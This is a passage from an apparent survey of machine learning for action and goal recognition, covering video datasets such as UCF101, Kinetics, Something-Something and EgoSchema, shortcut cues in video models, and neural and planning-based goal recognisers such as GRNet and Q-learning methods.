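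Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, used separate networks for appearance and motion. Their system labels a clip as follows:

1. The spatial network receives a single frame and gives each action a score. It has already learned to label ImageNet photographs, so only its last layer needs training on UCF101.
2. A separate program computes the optical flow between consecutive frames, which is how far each point in the picture has moved horizontally and vertically. Ten of these steps cover 0.4 seconds and produce 20 grids of numbers.
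3. The temporal network receives the 20 grids and also gives each action a score.
4. The system repeats this at 25 evenly spaced moments and averages each network's scores.
5. It combines the two sets of scores and picks the action with the highest result.

The spatial network alone was right 73.0% of the time, the temporal network 83.7%, and the two together 88.0%. The combined result only matched the best hand-designed features, but it showed that deep networks could compete with them.

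Much of the improvement came from the optical flow. When Simonyan and Zisserman trained networks on UCF101 alone, one given stacked raw frames reached 56.4% accuracy, and one given optical flow reached 81.0%. The system was not quite end-to-end, because people had written the program that measured motion.

The system did worst on hammering. The spatial network confused it with head massage, probably because clips of both often show faces. The temporal network confused hammering with brushing teeth, where a hand also moves back and forth. The averaging in step 4 discards the order of the 25 moments, so rearranging them would not change the system's answer.

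### Kinetics and 3D networks

UCF101 was too small to train large networks well. Its clips also came from only about 2,500 videos, and seven of the clips show the same person brushing her hair. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) introduced a much larger collection with only one clip from each video.

| | UCF101 | Kinetics (first version) |
|---|---|---|
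| Year | 2012 | 2017 |
| Clips | 13,320 | 306,245 |
| Source videos | About 2,500 | 306,245 |
| Actions | 101 | 400 |
| Typical clip length | 7 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Total length | 27 hours | About 850 hours |

By 2019 Kinetics had grown to about 650,000 clips of 700 actions, as Carreira, Noland and colleagues (2019) report in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset*.

With this much data, researchers could train 3D convolutional networks, whose filters cover several frames as well as an area of the picture. Such a filter can respond to a hand moving upwards, just as a 2D filter responds to an edge. But 3D filters have far more weights than 2D filters, and a network that starts from random weights needs many examples to set them.

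In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) found a better starting point for training video networks. They took a network already trained to label photographs and "inflated" its filters by copying each one along the time dimension and dividing the weights by the number of copies. In a filter that covers three frames, for example, a weight of 0.6 becomes 0.2 in each frame. If the three frames are identical, the filter responds exactly as the original did to a single photograph, so the network keeps what it learned from photographs when video training begins. Training then changes the copies separately. If the weights become −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the filter responds only to differences between the first and third frames.

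Carreira and Zisserman trained their network, I3D, on snippets of 64 frames, or about 2.6 seconds. At test time it processed the whole clip and averaged its predictions. They still found it useful to train a second copy on optical flow and average the two copies' predictions. The table shows how accuracy rose. Its two-stream figure for Kinetics comes from Carreira and Zisserman's own updated version of the two-stream system.

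| Year | Method | UCF101 | Kinetics, 400 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Counts of hand-designed features | 44.5% | – |
| 2014 | Deep network on stacked frames | 65.4% | – |
| 2014 | Two-stream network | 88.0% | 65.6% |
| 2017 | I3D | 98.0% | 74.2% |
| 2022 | InternVideo | – | 91.1% |

A successor to InternVideo reached 92.1% on Kinetics in 2024. A perfect score may be impossible, because some clips show two of the listed actions, such as texting while driving, but have only one label.

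The improvement on UCF101 came from training data as well as better architecture. On one standard split of the data, training I3D on Kinetics first raised its score from 93.4% to 98.0%, removing about two thirds of its errors. Researchers also continued to build video networks from networks for pictures. *Image-to-Video Transfer Learning based on Image-Language Foundation Models* (2025) surveys many later methods that adapt CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, to video.

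### What a single frame gives away

A network can label a clip correctly without using the movement in it. If Alice is standing in a swimming pool, "swimming" is a good guess even from a photograph.

*What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much one 3D network, C3D, relied on motion. Replacing each 16-frame clip with copies of a single frame reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points on UCF101 and 15 on Kinetics. These drops may overstate the network's reliance on motion. It had never been trained on frozen clips, so it might have failed because they were unlike its training data. The chosen frame might also have been a bad one, for example from a moment when a skater had left the picture.

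The researchers dealt with each problem separately. They trained a second network to turn a single frame into a 16-frame clip that C3D would respond to as it normally does to a video. This generator received neither the action label nor any other frames from the original clip, so any movement it added was a guess. They also tried different frames and kept the one that gave C3D's most confident answer.

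| Input to C3D | UCF101 | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16 frames | 79% | 47% |
| One frame, repeated | 54% | 31% |
| One well-chosen frame, with invented movement | About 73% | About 42% |

The real movement changed C3D's accuracy by less than one percentage point for about 40% of the actions in UCF101 and 35% of those in Kinetics. Walking a dog was one of these actions, since the dog is visible in any frame, but push-ups and juggling did need the real movement. These figures describe what C3D had learned, and a better network might have made more use of motion, but they show that a network could get respectable scores on both tests while mostly ignoring it.

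The way Kay and colleagues built Kinetics probably contributed to this. To find an action within a long video, they ran image classifiers on individual frames and cut a clip around the frames with the highest scores. People then checked the clips. This method favours clips with at least one frame from which an image classifier can guess the action. Kay and colleagues were not very concerned that it would reduce variety, since each clip contains hundreds of other frames. In their tests, optical flow was over five times as accurate as single frames for recognising rock-paper-scissors, but almost useless for recognising someone making a sandwich.

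Scenery is another clue to the action. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) took a network trained only to recognise types of places, kept its weights fixed, and trained a simple classifier on its output to name the actions in UCF101. The classifier was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. This was more accurate than the 2012 results from hand-designed features, even though those features included information about motion.

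A network that depends on scenery will make mistakes when people do something unusual for the place, such as singing on a baseball field. Choi and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding two penalties during training. One applied when a second classifier could tell the type of place from the network's internal features. The other applied when the network was confident about the action in a clip with the people blanked out. The second classifier's accuracy at identifying the type of place fell from 29.7% to 2.9%.

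They then trained each version further on new sets of actions. The penalties raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF101, and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48, a collection of 48 types of dive in similar surroundings. The gains tended to be larger where the scenery was less useful for identifying the action, which supports their explanation. But accuracy on Diving48 was still poor, so penalising a network for using the background was evidently not enough to teach it to tell dives apart.

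Similar shortcuts exist when the task is to answer questions about a video or match it to a description. In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (2022), Buch and colleagues built an "atemporal probe", which picks one frame from a small sample without knowing the frames' order and answers from that frame alone. This was a stronger test than using a random frame, because the probe could avoid uninformative frames. They found that a system could often match or beat the best video models without understanding the order of events, even on tests meant to require more than a single frame. They also used the probe to find questions that could not be answered from a single frame, which better test whether a model understands time.

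### Actions that need movement

Other researchers tried to remove the shortcuts from the data. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2021) shuffled the frames of clips to find actions that are hard to recognise out of order. Yawning, sneezing and crying, for example, can look alike in a still picture. An earlier version of the paper (2019) reports that the ranking of video networks changed when they were tested only on such actions. The network with the best overall score was therefore not necessarily the best at using the order of frames.

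Something-Something, first released in 2017, avoids most clues from objects and scenery by design. Its labels are templates such as "pushing something from left to right" or "pretending to pick something up", and people filmed themselves acting them out with whatever they had at home. A still image of a hand beside a cup doesn't show which way the cup is moving. The second version has 174 labels and, according to *VideoSEMA* (2026), about 220,000 videos of two to six seconds.

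Networks for still pictures do badly on it. *The TIME Machine* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output:

| Network | What it was trained on | Accuracy on Something-Something |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, four frames | Pictures with captions | 18.6% |
| DINOv3, four frames | Pictures | 22.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | 49.8% |

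Networks do much better when fully trained on Something-Something. InternVideo reached 77.2% in 2022, and *PKS^4* (2026) reports 74.3% for a network that processes 32 frames. Deep networks can therefore learn to use movement if the training data require it, and the weakness Huang and colleagues found was at least partly due to the data. However, Something-Something tests movement over a few seconds, whereas Alice's breakfast takes several minutes.

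### How much video a person needs

Longer clips do not necessarily make a harder test, since one second of a ten-minute video may contain the answer. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshulakov and Malik, 2023) proposed a better measure, the temporal certificate, which is the smallest set of excerpts a person would need to watch to be convinced that an answer is correct. The certificate length is the total length of those excerpts, excluding the time spent searching for them.

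The person is allowed to know the rules of the test, including the rule that each Kinetics clip has exactly one label. If a ten-second clip shows somebody skiing, a few frames of skiing are therefore enough to label it. Without that rule, the person would have to watch all ten seconds to make sure that none of the other 399 actions occurs.

Mangalam and colleagues estimated certificate lengths for 15 datasets, including their own, EgoSchema. It has over 5,000 multiple-choice questions about three-minute videos that people recorded with wearable cameras during everyday activities. A typical question is about the overall purpose of someone's behaviour. Language models wrote the questions from descriptions of the videos, and people kept only those with certificates of at least 30 seconds.

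| Task | Certificate length |
|---|---|
| Naming the action in a Kinetics clip | A fraction of a second |
| Most of the other datasets | Roughly 1 to 10 seconds |
| The dataset with the second-longest certificates | About 18 seconds |
| Answering an EgoSchema question | About 100 seconds |

One existing task was to find a described moment in a film. The films average 110 minutes and the moments 4.1 seconds, so a few seconds of film are enough to check an answer.

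When EgoSchema appeared, people answered 76% of its questions correctly. The best model, a version of InternVideo, scored 32.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. Giving it 90 frames instead of ten raised its score by less than one point. The comparison with people is a little unfair, since the researchers had not trained the model for these questions and had to adapt it to multiple choice. Even so, a model that had done well at naming short actions on Kinetics did poorly on questions about what somebody was doing over three minutes.

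A model may be able to guess an answer from less video than the certificate length, which measures how much a person needs to watch to be sure. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports that a language model scored 31.3% on EgoSchema without any video, almost as much as InternVideo had scored with it. A later model reached about 51% from a single frame, so that score owed little to following events over time. The same model got only 9.1% on EgoTempo, a newer test whose questions require the whole video. Part of the drop is because EgoTempo's questions are open-ended, which makes the answers harder to guess.

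### Breakfast and Charades

Researchers also worked on longer activities throughout this period. In 2014 Hilde Kuehne and colleagues released Breakfast, a dataset of videos in which 52 people prepare ten breakfast items, including coffee, juice and cereal, in 18 kitchens. The videos last a little over two minutes on average, about fifty times as long as the snippets on which I3D trained. Each video has labels for the item being prepared and for individual steps, such as taking a bowl or pouring milk.

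Kuehne and colleagues borrowed their method from speech recognition. They treated the steps of an activity as words, recognised each with a hidden Markov model, and used a grammar to specify which steps could follow which. The method resembles the plan grammars of the 1990s, but takes video as input.

Later systems used deep networks in two stages. A network such as I3D first turned each short stretch of video into a list of numbers, and a second network processed the sequence of lists. The first network's weights usually stayed fixed, because training both stages together on thousands of frames took too much memory. In 2019 one such system, MS-TCN, labelled 66.3% of the frames in the Breakfast dataset with the right step. Labelling every frame is harder than naming one action in a trimmed clip, because the system also has to find where each step begins and ends.

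Charades, a dataset from 2016, has 9,848 videos of about 30 seconds, in which 267 people act out short scripts at home. The scripts combine everyday actions, such as picking up a book, sitting down and drinking from a cup. The dataset labels 157 actions, and a video usually contains several of them, sometimes at once. Because a video can have several correct labels, researchers score systems by mean average precision, which is high if a system ranks the videos that contain an action above those that do not.

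SlowFast, a leading video network of 2019, reached 79.8% accuracy on Kinetics and 42.5% mean average precision on Charades. These measures are not equivalent, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much harder Charades is, but the network was clearly far from solving it. Charades also had far fewer training videos, and its backgrounds were less helpful for identifying actions, since most of the actions on its list could happen in a living room.

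Neither dataset was normally used to test whether a system could infer a goal early. A system that names the dish in a Breakfast video usually receives the whole video, which may end by showing the finished food, such as cereal in a bowl.

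## Neural networks trained to recognise goals, 2014 to 2026

The first deep networks for goal recognition learned from video game logs, which record each action by name, so the networks did not have to identify actions from images. Wookhee Min and colleagues at North Carolina State University used Crystal Island, an educational game in which the player must find out what is making the scientists at a remote research camp ill.

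### Crystal Island

*Deep Learning-Based Goal Recognition in Open-Ended Digital Games* (Min, Ha and colleagues, 2014) used logs of 77,182 actions by 137 eighth-grade students. The network classified each player's goal as one of seven, such as speaking with the camp's cook, testing contaminated food in the laboratory or submitting a diagnosis. The game does not list these goals, so players discover them as they explore. On average, players performed 86 actions for each goal achieved.

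The researchers labelled each action with the next goal the player achieved, without asking players what they were trying to do. They removed the action that achieved the goal, because talking to the cook, for example, reveals the goal of talking to the cook. These labels are a rough guide to what players intended. A player who wandered into the dining hall and happened to meet the cook gets the same label as one who went there to find him. Researchers later added a drag-and-drop planning tool to the game, which students used to set out their own goals.

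The network received four properties of each action: its type, its location, how far the story had advanced, and the goals already achieved. There were 19 types and 39 locations. Training had two stages:

1. Each layer learned to reconstruct its input after the program had set half of the numbers to zero. This stage needs no labels, and it forces the layer to learn which properties tend to occur together.
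2. The whole network then learned to predict the goal from the labelled examples.

The best network received the last five actions and was right 62.3% of the time. A Markov logic network, which combines hand-written logical rules with learned weights, was right 48.4% of the time on the same data. Much of the gain probably came from the longer history, since networks that received only the latest action averaged 48.7% and those that received five averaged 60.4%. Telling the network which object or person an action involved did not help.

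Min and colleagues' method removed the logical rules, but people still chose the properties that described each action, although Min and colleagues wrote that it eliminated the need for "labor-intensive feature engineering". Bisson, Larochelle and Kabanza, in *Using a Recursive Neural Network to Learn an Agent's Decision Model* (2015), called this reliance on an expert a fundamental limitation. Maynard and colleagues noted that the input was not raw events such as mouse clicks and key presses. The network therefore made the whole inference from encoded actions to goal, but it was not strictly end-to-end.

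In *Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2016), the group switched to an LSTM, which reads the actions one at a time. *A Generalized Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Player Goal Recognition* (Min, Baikadi and colleagues, 2016) then compared it with the older methods on Crystal Island and on a second game for younger children. A year later, *Deep LSTM-Based Goal Recognition Models for Open-World Digital Games* (Min, Mott and colleagues) added a second LSTM layer.

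| Recogniser | Crystal Island, 7 goals | Second game, 12 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common goal | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| Markov logic network, newer rules | 55.2% | 24.4% |
| 2014 network | 62.4% | 32.3% |
| LSTM, one layer | 66.4% | 35.3% |
| LSTM, two layers | 67.7% | – |

The second game had about ten times as much data, from 828 students, yet accuracy was much lower. It had more goals, which makes the task harder, but it also let players start several quests at once and pursue the goals of each in any order. The network treated every sequence of actions as serving a single goal.

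An LSTM can in principle use a long history, but the researchers kept only the last ten actions of each sequence to save training time. For anything earlier, the network had only the record of goals already achieved and how far the story had advanced.

The group also found a flaw in the usual measure of how early a recogniser settles on the right goal. The measure leaves out sequences where the recogniser ends up wrong, so a method that succeeds only on easy cases can look quick. By this measure, the Markov logic network settled after 31% of the actions and the one-layer LSTM after 33%. But the Markov logic network ended on the right goal in only 49% of sequences, against 71% for the LSTM. When the researchers counted each failure as slightly more than 100%, the figures rose to 68% for the Markov logic network and 53% for the LSTM.

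The LSTMs' accuracy peaked about a fifth of the way to a goal, then fell until about two fifths. Min and colleagues suspected that it fell because players were crossing the large outdoor area between buildings, when their actions give little evidence of their goal. Accuracy may have peaked early because players tended to choose a goal close to the previous one.

### Networks combined with plan libraries

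Other researchers kept the plan library and used a network for the part that people found hardest to specify. PHATT and its successors need probabilities for the agent's choices of goals, methods and next actions, and by default they treat all the choices as equally likely. Bisson and colleagues trained a network to learn the choices instead:

1. A conventional program uses the library to generate explanations for the actions so far, each a set of plan trees as in PHATT.
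2. The network stores a list of numbers for every action and subgoal in the library. Working up each tree, it combines the lists for the parts of a plan into a list for the plan. It uses different weights for parts that the observer has seen and parts still to come, and further weights for the order in which they must happen.
3. It combines the lists for all the trees in an explanation and converts the result into a score.
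4. Training raises the score of the correct explanation relative to the wrong ones.

The researchers used the Monroe emergency plans, a kitchen domain and a domain based on the strategy game StarCraft. Overall, the network ranked the true goal higher than Yappr, a faster successor of PHATT, did in all three. It also beat Ramírez and Geffner's method in the two domains where they could be compared, except early in the StarCraft scenarios. The agent in those scenarios had three goals at once, and the methods based on a library could not identify all three until the observations included actions from all three plans. Ramírez and Geffner's method, which used a planner, could evaluate every combination of goals from the start and stayed ahead for about the first 40% of the actions.

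In the kitchen and StarCraft domains, a program had generated the actions by choosing among options with equal probability. This matches Yappr's default assumption exactly, so neither domain was a good test of whether the network could learn an agent's preferences.

A neural network can also supply the observations for a symbolic recogniser. Granada, Pereira and colleagues, in *Hybrid Activity and Plan Recognition for Video Streams* (2017), used videos of people cooking five egg dishes, including boiled eggs, omelettes, and ham and eggs. A convolutional network labelled each frame with one of eight actions, such as breaking, mixing or peeling, or with "none". A symbolic program then compared the sequence of labels with a library of recipes, which the researchers had written from the training videos.

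The network labelled about 70% of the frames correctly. But when the program used these labels to infer the recipe in ten test videos, its average score was 0.18. It scored one for a video if it returned only the right recipe, one half if it returned the right recipe and one other, and so on. The right recipe was among its answers for three videos. A program that always returned all five recipes would have averaged 0.20.

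This failure had several causes. Three of the test videos followed sequences that did not occur in training, so the library did not contain them. Scrambled eggs and omelettes could share the same sequence of actions. The library also made no allowance for errors, so a single mislabelled frame could rule out the right recipe. The network recognised only 10% of the frames that showed peeling, a step in making boiled eggs. It often labelled breaking an egg as peeling one, because both happen over the same bowl with the same objects.

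The 70% figure therefore gave almost no indication of how well the whole system would work. A probabilistic recogniser could have allowed for the errors, as hidden Markov models did in the early 2000s for errors in people's positions. Granada and colleagues proposed replacing the library with a planner, which would also handle recipes nobody had written down.

*Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) describes a later hybrid, from 2020, in which an LSTM filled gaps in the recorded sequence of states. A planning-based recogniser then inferred the goal from this more complete sequence, so the reasoning still relied on a domain model.

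### Learned states and learned beliefs

To build a domain model, somebody has to decide which facts describe the world. In 2018, Leonardo Amado and colleagues tried to learn these facts from pictures of simple games, such as sliding-tile puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. One network compressed each picture into a short code designed to resemble a list of true and false facts. An LSTM took the codes for a sequence of pictures and predicted the code of the goal, which a decoder then turned back into a picture.

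This method can produce a goal instead of choosing one from a list. It worked well on the puzzles, but Maynard and colleagues doubted that it would transfer to real settings, because it depends on extracting something like the domain's rules from changes between pictures. Unlike a picture of a sliding-tile puzzle, which shows the puzzle's complete state, a picture of Alice's kitchen doesn't show what is in the cupboards or whether the coffee machine has water.

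At DeepMind, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network to predict the behaviour of many different artificial agents. The agents moved around small grids with walls and four coloured objects, and differed in which objects they preferred. The system had three parts:

- The character network received examples of an agent's past behaviour and summarised what that agent was like.
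- The mental state network summarised the agent's behaviour in the current episode.
- The prediction network combined the two summaries with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next move, the object it would take and the squares it would visit.

Because the system had trained on many agents, it could make predictions about a new agent from a few examples without further training. In Alice's case, it would use what she did on previous mornings to interpret what she is doing today.

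The researchers also tested whether the network could predict the effects of a false belief. An agent that could see only nearby squares had to visit one place before going to its favourite object. While it was there, the experimenters sometimes moved the objects without the agent seeing. The network learned to predict that the agent would head for the object's old position, although no one had programmed it with a definition of belief.

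This result was notable, even in such a small world, because Kautz's theory could not represent an actor with a mistaken belief. It is weaker evidence about people, who hold false beliefs about far more than the positions of four objects. Training also required many agents whose behaviour the researchers could generate at will.

### Networks against planners

In 2019, Maynard and colleagues wrote that deep learning was making "significant inroads on various pattern recognition problems, except for intention recognition". They knew of no systematic comparison between an end-to-end network and a symbolic recogniser, so they ran one on five synthetic domains. They expected the symbolic methods to perform better, because those methods reason explicitly about sequences of decisions.

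| Domain | What the recogniser had to infer | Candidate goals | Actions observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Where an agent on a StarCraft map is going | 5 | Depends on the path |
| Computer intrusion | What a hacker wants to achieve | 6 | 8 to 14 |
| Kitchen | Whether a cook is making breakfast, lunch or dinner | 3 | 3 to 8 |
| Blocks | Which word an agent is spelling | 21 | 6 to 10 |
| Deliveries | Where packages have to go | 10 | 16 to 22 |

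For navigation they shrank 20 maps to 64 by 64 squares and placed one starting point and five destinations on each. They compared Masters and Sardiña's fast version of cost-based recognition with four networks:

- A fully connected network had four layers of 200 units and received the coordinates of the agent's positions.
- An LSTM with 200 units received the same coordinates.
- A convolutional network with eight layers received the map as a picture, with separate channels for the start, the destinations, the observed path and the walkable squares.
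- A second convolutional network was similar but trained on all the maps, and it gave a probability for every square instead of for five fixed destinations.

The first three trained on a single map at a time, with 100 paths. The paths stopped after 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the journey, so the test measured early recognition rather than recognition from scattered observations. In the other four domains, a simpler fully connected network trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples and was compared with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, run with an optimal planner. An LSTM took longer to train on these domains and was not noticeably better.

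Maynard and colleagues counted only the top-ranked goal and broke ties at random. They considered the usual practice of accepting any tied goal unrealistic. This rule most affects cost-based recognisers, which often give several goals exactly the same probability. The stricter rule is fair if a system has to act on one answer.

On single maps, the convolutional network was the most accurate, and both it and the fully connected network beat the cost-based method. In the other four domains, the network beat Ramírez and Geffner's method in almost every comparison. It was also much faster there. Training took about a minute and each prediction about a millisecond, while the planner needed minutes and sometimes hours. For navigation, the difference depended on the method:

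| Method | Preparation | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 10 seconds | 10 microseconds |
| LSTM | 30 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Convolutional network, one map | 10 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Convolutional network, all maps | 20 minutes | 4 milliseconds |
| Ramírez and Geffner | None | 1 second |
| Masters and Sardiña | 7 seconds | 10 microseconds |

Once it had stored the costs for a map, the fast cost-based method was therefore as quick as any network.

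The network trained on all the maps did far worse. Its early predictions were right about 20% of the time, the same as random guessing among five destinations. It could identify the destination from a complete path but not predict it in advance. A planner avoids this problem on a new map because it computes the shortest routes afresh.

Maynard and colleagues suggested that their networks may have succeeded by learning regularities in how the paths were generated, which would make the result less impressive. They had generated the paths with a search program that occasionally misjudged distances, to imitate imperfect behaviour. When several routes to a destination were equally short, the program tended to choose similar ones each time. A network could therefore learn that paths to destination A usually pass to the left of a lake, even though the right-hand route is just as short. The cost-based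 method treated both routes as equally good evidence for A.

They argued that this bias resembles real life, because people also tend to take the same road when others are as good or better. This is a good reply to the complaint that the networks learned something irrelevant. A network could learn from Alice's past mornings that she always fetches her coffee from the pantry, a habit that misleads a recogniser based on costs. But the habits in the experiment belonged to a search program, so the results do not show how regular people are, or how many mornings a network would need to learn Alice's habits. The results from the network trained on all the maps also suggest that a habit learned in one kitchen may be useless in another.

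In the comparison, even a small, ordinary network could recognise goals when it received short sequences of symbols or positions, a fixed list of goals, and plenty of examples from the same source as the test. Deep learning's slow progress therefore needs explaining only under harder conditions, such as raw video, unfamiliar places, and long activities with little training data.

The same group then combined the two approaches. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes a network that receives plan costs from a planner as part of its input. These costs measure how hard each goal would be to reach from the current state, so the network does not have to learn this from examples. It can still learn habits that the costs do not capture, but the system again needs a domain model.

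### GRNet

The networks that Maynard and colleagues tested on single maps had one output for each candidate goal, so changing the set of goals meant retraining the network. Chiari and colleagues avoided this in GRNet by predicting the facts that make up a goal. For example, the goal of having block F on block C and block C on block B consists of two facts, each of which can also appear in other goals.

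GRNet works as follows:

1. It converts the name of each observed action into a list of numbers, which it adjusts during training.
2. An LSTM processes these lists in order.
3. An attention layer calculates how much weight to give each action and produces a weighted average of the LSTM's outputs.
4. A final layer gives every possible fact in the domain a value between 0 and 1, which represents how likely the fact is to be part of the goal.
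5. The program adds up the values of the facts in each candidate goal and picks the goal with the highest total.

In symbols, the score of goal G is

score(G) = Σ *o*(f), summed over the facts f in G

where *o*(f) is the network's output for fact f. In the paper's example, an agent picks up block C, stacks it on B and picks up F. One candidate goal is F on C and C on B. The other is G on H and H on F. The network gives "C on B" a value of 1.000 and "F on C" 0.017, so that goal scores 1.017. The other goal scores 0.003.

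The drawback of adding the values is that, because none is negative, a goal that includes all of another goal's facts can never score lower than that goal. If the candidates were "coffee" and "coffee and cereal", GRNet would never rank coffee alone higher.

The researchers trained one network for each of six planning domains, with 55,000 examples per domain. Each example contained between 30% and 70% of the actions in a planner-generated plan, scattered through the plan. They compared GRNet with Pereira and colleagues' landmark-based recogniser, whose ties they counted as correct. The table gives the percentage of problems that each solved.

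| Domain | Landmarks, 30% of actions | GRNet, 30% | Landmarks, 70% of actions | GRNet, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 38.9 | 53.4 | 76.0 | 82.6 |
| Depots | 45.9 | 60.9 | 82.1 | 86.3 |
| Drivers | 43.9 | 61.4 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| Deliveries | 50.1 | 65.7 | 82.6 | 87.4 |
| Satellites | 69.0 | 71.9 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| Air travel | 47.9 | 77.0 | 87.1 | 96.0 |

GRNet's average lead was about 16 percentage points with 30% of the actions but only five with 70%, probably because knowledge of how plans usually go matters most when there is little evidence. GRNet was also faster, taking 0.06 seconds per problem compared with 1.16.

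Chiari and colleagues also tested GRNet on plans from a second planner, which they had not used to generate the training data, and the results were very similar. This is some evidence that GRNet had not merely learned patterns specific to one program's plans, which was the weakness of the navigation experiment. However, both planners produce purposeful plans without the lapses and changes of mind that people have.

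GRNet needs many training examples. In the satellite domain, it was less than 40% accurate when trained on a fifth of the data, even with 70% of the actions observed. Training on three fifths raised accuracy above 60%, and doubling the full set added little. No one has 55,000 labelled plans for most activities, so the researchers generated theirs from a domain model. GRNet doesn't need that model at recognition time, but somebody still had to write it, so the method reduces the planning work more than the modelling work.

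### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can produce a recogniser without a domain model or examples of other people's plans, as long as a program can practise in the environment. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) have a program practise reaching each candidate goal and learn a table of Q-values for it. A Q-value, Q(*s*, *a*), is the estimated total reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The recogniser then compares the observed actions with each goal's table.

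Suppose reaching a goal earns a reward of one, which loses a tenth of its value for every further action Alice needs. She walks to the pantry and takes the cereal box. After the walk she is three actions from her cereal, so the Q-value is 0.9³ = 0.73, while coffee is still seven actions away.

| Alice's action | Q-value for cereal | Q-value for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the pantry | 0.73 | 0.48 |
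| Takes the cereal box | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Total | 1.54 | 0.96 |

One of the paper's three measures picks the goal with the highest total, which here is cereal. This measure favours nearby goals. If Alice had started beside the coffee machine, coffee would have had high values almost whatever she did. The other two measures compare her actions with the policy for each goal, which is what the program would do in her place to reach that goal.

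This is close to the inverse planning of Baker and colleagues, whose maze models also used a value for each combination of action, situation and goal. Those models calculated the values from a known map, whereas Q-learning estimates them from practice. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi report that their recogniser matched the best existing methods on standard domains and outperformed them when observations were noisy.

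Like the stored values in the maze models, these tables are impractical in a large or continuous environment. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2024) replaces them with networks that learn a policy for each goal, so it can handle continuous movement. But even with bigger networks, the method still assumes that the observed agent is fairly rational, because a program that learns by practice learns good ways of reaching a goal rather than a particular person's ways. It would misinterpret Alice's trips to the pantry for coffee, just as a planner would.

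### Goals that change after training

A household robot will encounter goals that nobody listed when it was built. The methods so far differ in how much work it takes to add a new goal or domain.

| Recogniser | A new goal | A new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island networks | Retrain on logs of players who achieved it | Choose new properties, collect new logs and retrain |
| Network that ranks explanations from a library | Extend the library and retrain | Write a new library and retrain |
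| Network that labels cooking actions for a library | Add a recipe, and retrain only if it has new actions | Write a new library, label new videos and retrain |
| Navigation networks for a single map | Retrain | Retrain, even for another map |
| GRNet | Nothing, if training covered all its facts and the actions used to reach it | Generate new examples and retrain |
| One learned policy per goal | Practise the new goal | Practise every goal again |

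A planning-based recogniser needs no training in any of these cases. For a new goal it only needs a description of the goal, and for a new domain it needs a new model.

In 2024, Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues made the problem explicit in *ODGR*, short for "online dynamic goal recognition". In their formulation, the recogniser first learns about the domain, then later receives the candidate goals and must recognise them quickly. The goals can change again. As a first attempt, they reused policies for known destinations to recognise new ones in a navigation task.

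Shamir and Mirsky's *GRAML* (2025) compares action sequences instead of using a policy for each goal. It trains a recurrent network on pairs of sequences, moving the network's outputs closer together if both sequences lead to the same goal and further apart if they do not. The recogniser can add a goal from as little as one example of an agent reaching it. It then assigns a new sequence to the goal whose example has the nearest output. If the robot has seen Alice make porridge once, it could add porridge to its list without retraining. But a single example may be misleading if there are several very different ways to reach the goal.

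*General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (2025) uses a policy network that receives the goal as an input along with the current situation. After practising many goals, such a network can suggest actions for a goal that it has never practised. A recogniser can then ask how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate goal:

P(O | G) = π(*a*₁ | *s*₁, G) × π(*a*₂ | *s*₂, G) × … × π(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ, G)

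Here π(*a* | *s*, G) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in situation *s* when the goal is G. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, as it did for the cost-based methods. A new goal requires no further training if it resembles the goals used in training, but the policy may be unreliable for a very different goal, which would make the likelihoods unreliable too.

The paper also addresses new environments with meta-learning, in which a program trains in many environments so that it needs only a little more training in the next. The program must still do that extra training in the new environment, which is easy in a simulated maze and much harder in a real kitchen.

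## Why goal-directed sequences were harder to learn

Deep learning's slow progress on long activities has six possible technical explanations. An explanation that concerns the problem itself should apply to people and planning programs as much as to neural networks, while one that concerns the data or methods of the 2010s should apply mainly to networks and matter less as data and methods improve.

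### Early actions fit several goals

The label of a Kinetics clip describes something that happens in the clip, but a recogniser often has to name a goal before it has been achieved. If two goals begin with the same actions, those actions do not show which one the agent is pursuing.

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, proposed a measure of how long this can last. Worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is the largest number of steps an agent can take while following a lowest-cost plan for one goal that is also the start of a lowest-cost plan for another:

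wcd = the length of the longest opening that lowest-cost plans for two different goals share

Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. In the version below, a passenger enters at S and moves one square at a time, up or sideways, to gate D or gate I.

```
D . . . I
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . S . .
```

Both gates are six steps away. A passenger who walks straight up is on a shortest route to both for four steps, so the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is 4. Her first step to the left or right reveals her goal, because it would be a wasted step on the way to the other gate.

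Most passengers would reveal their goal sooner. Each gate has 15 shortest routes, only one of which starts with four steps up. If passengers are equally likely to take any of these routes, and the two gates are equally popular, one can calculate the highest accuracy that any recogniser could reach:

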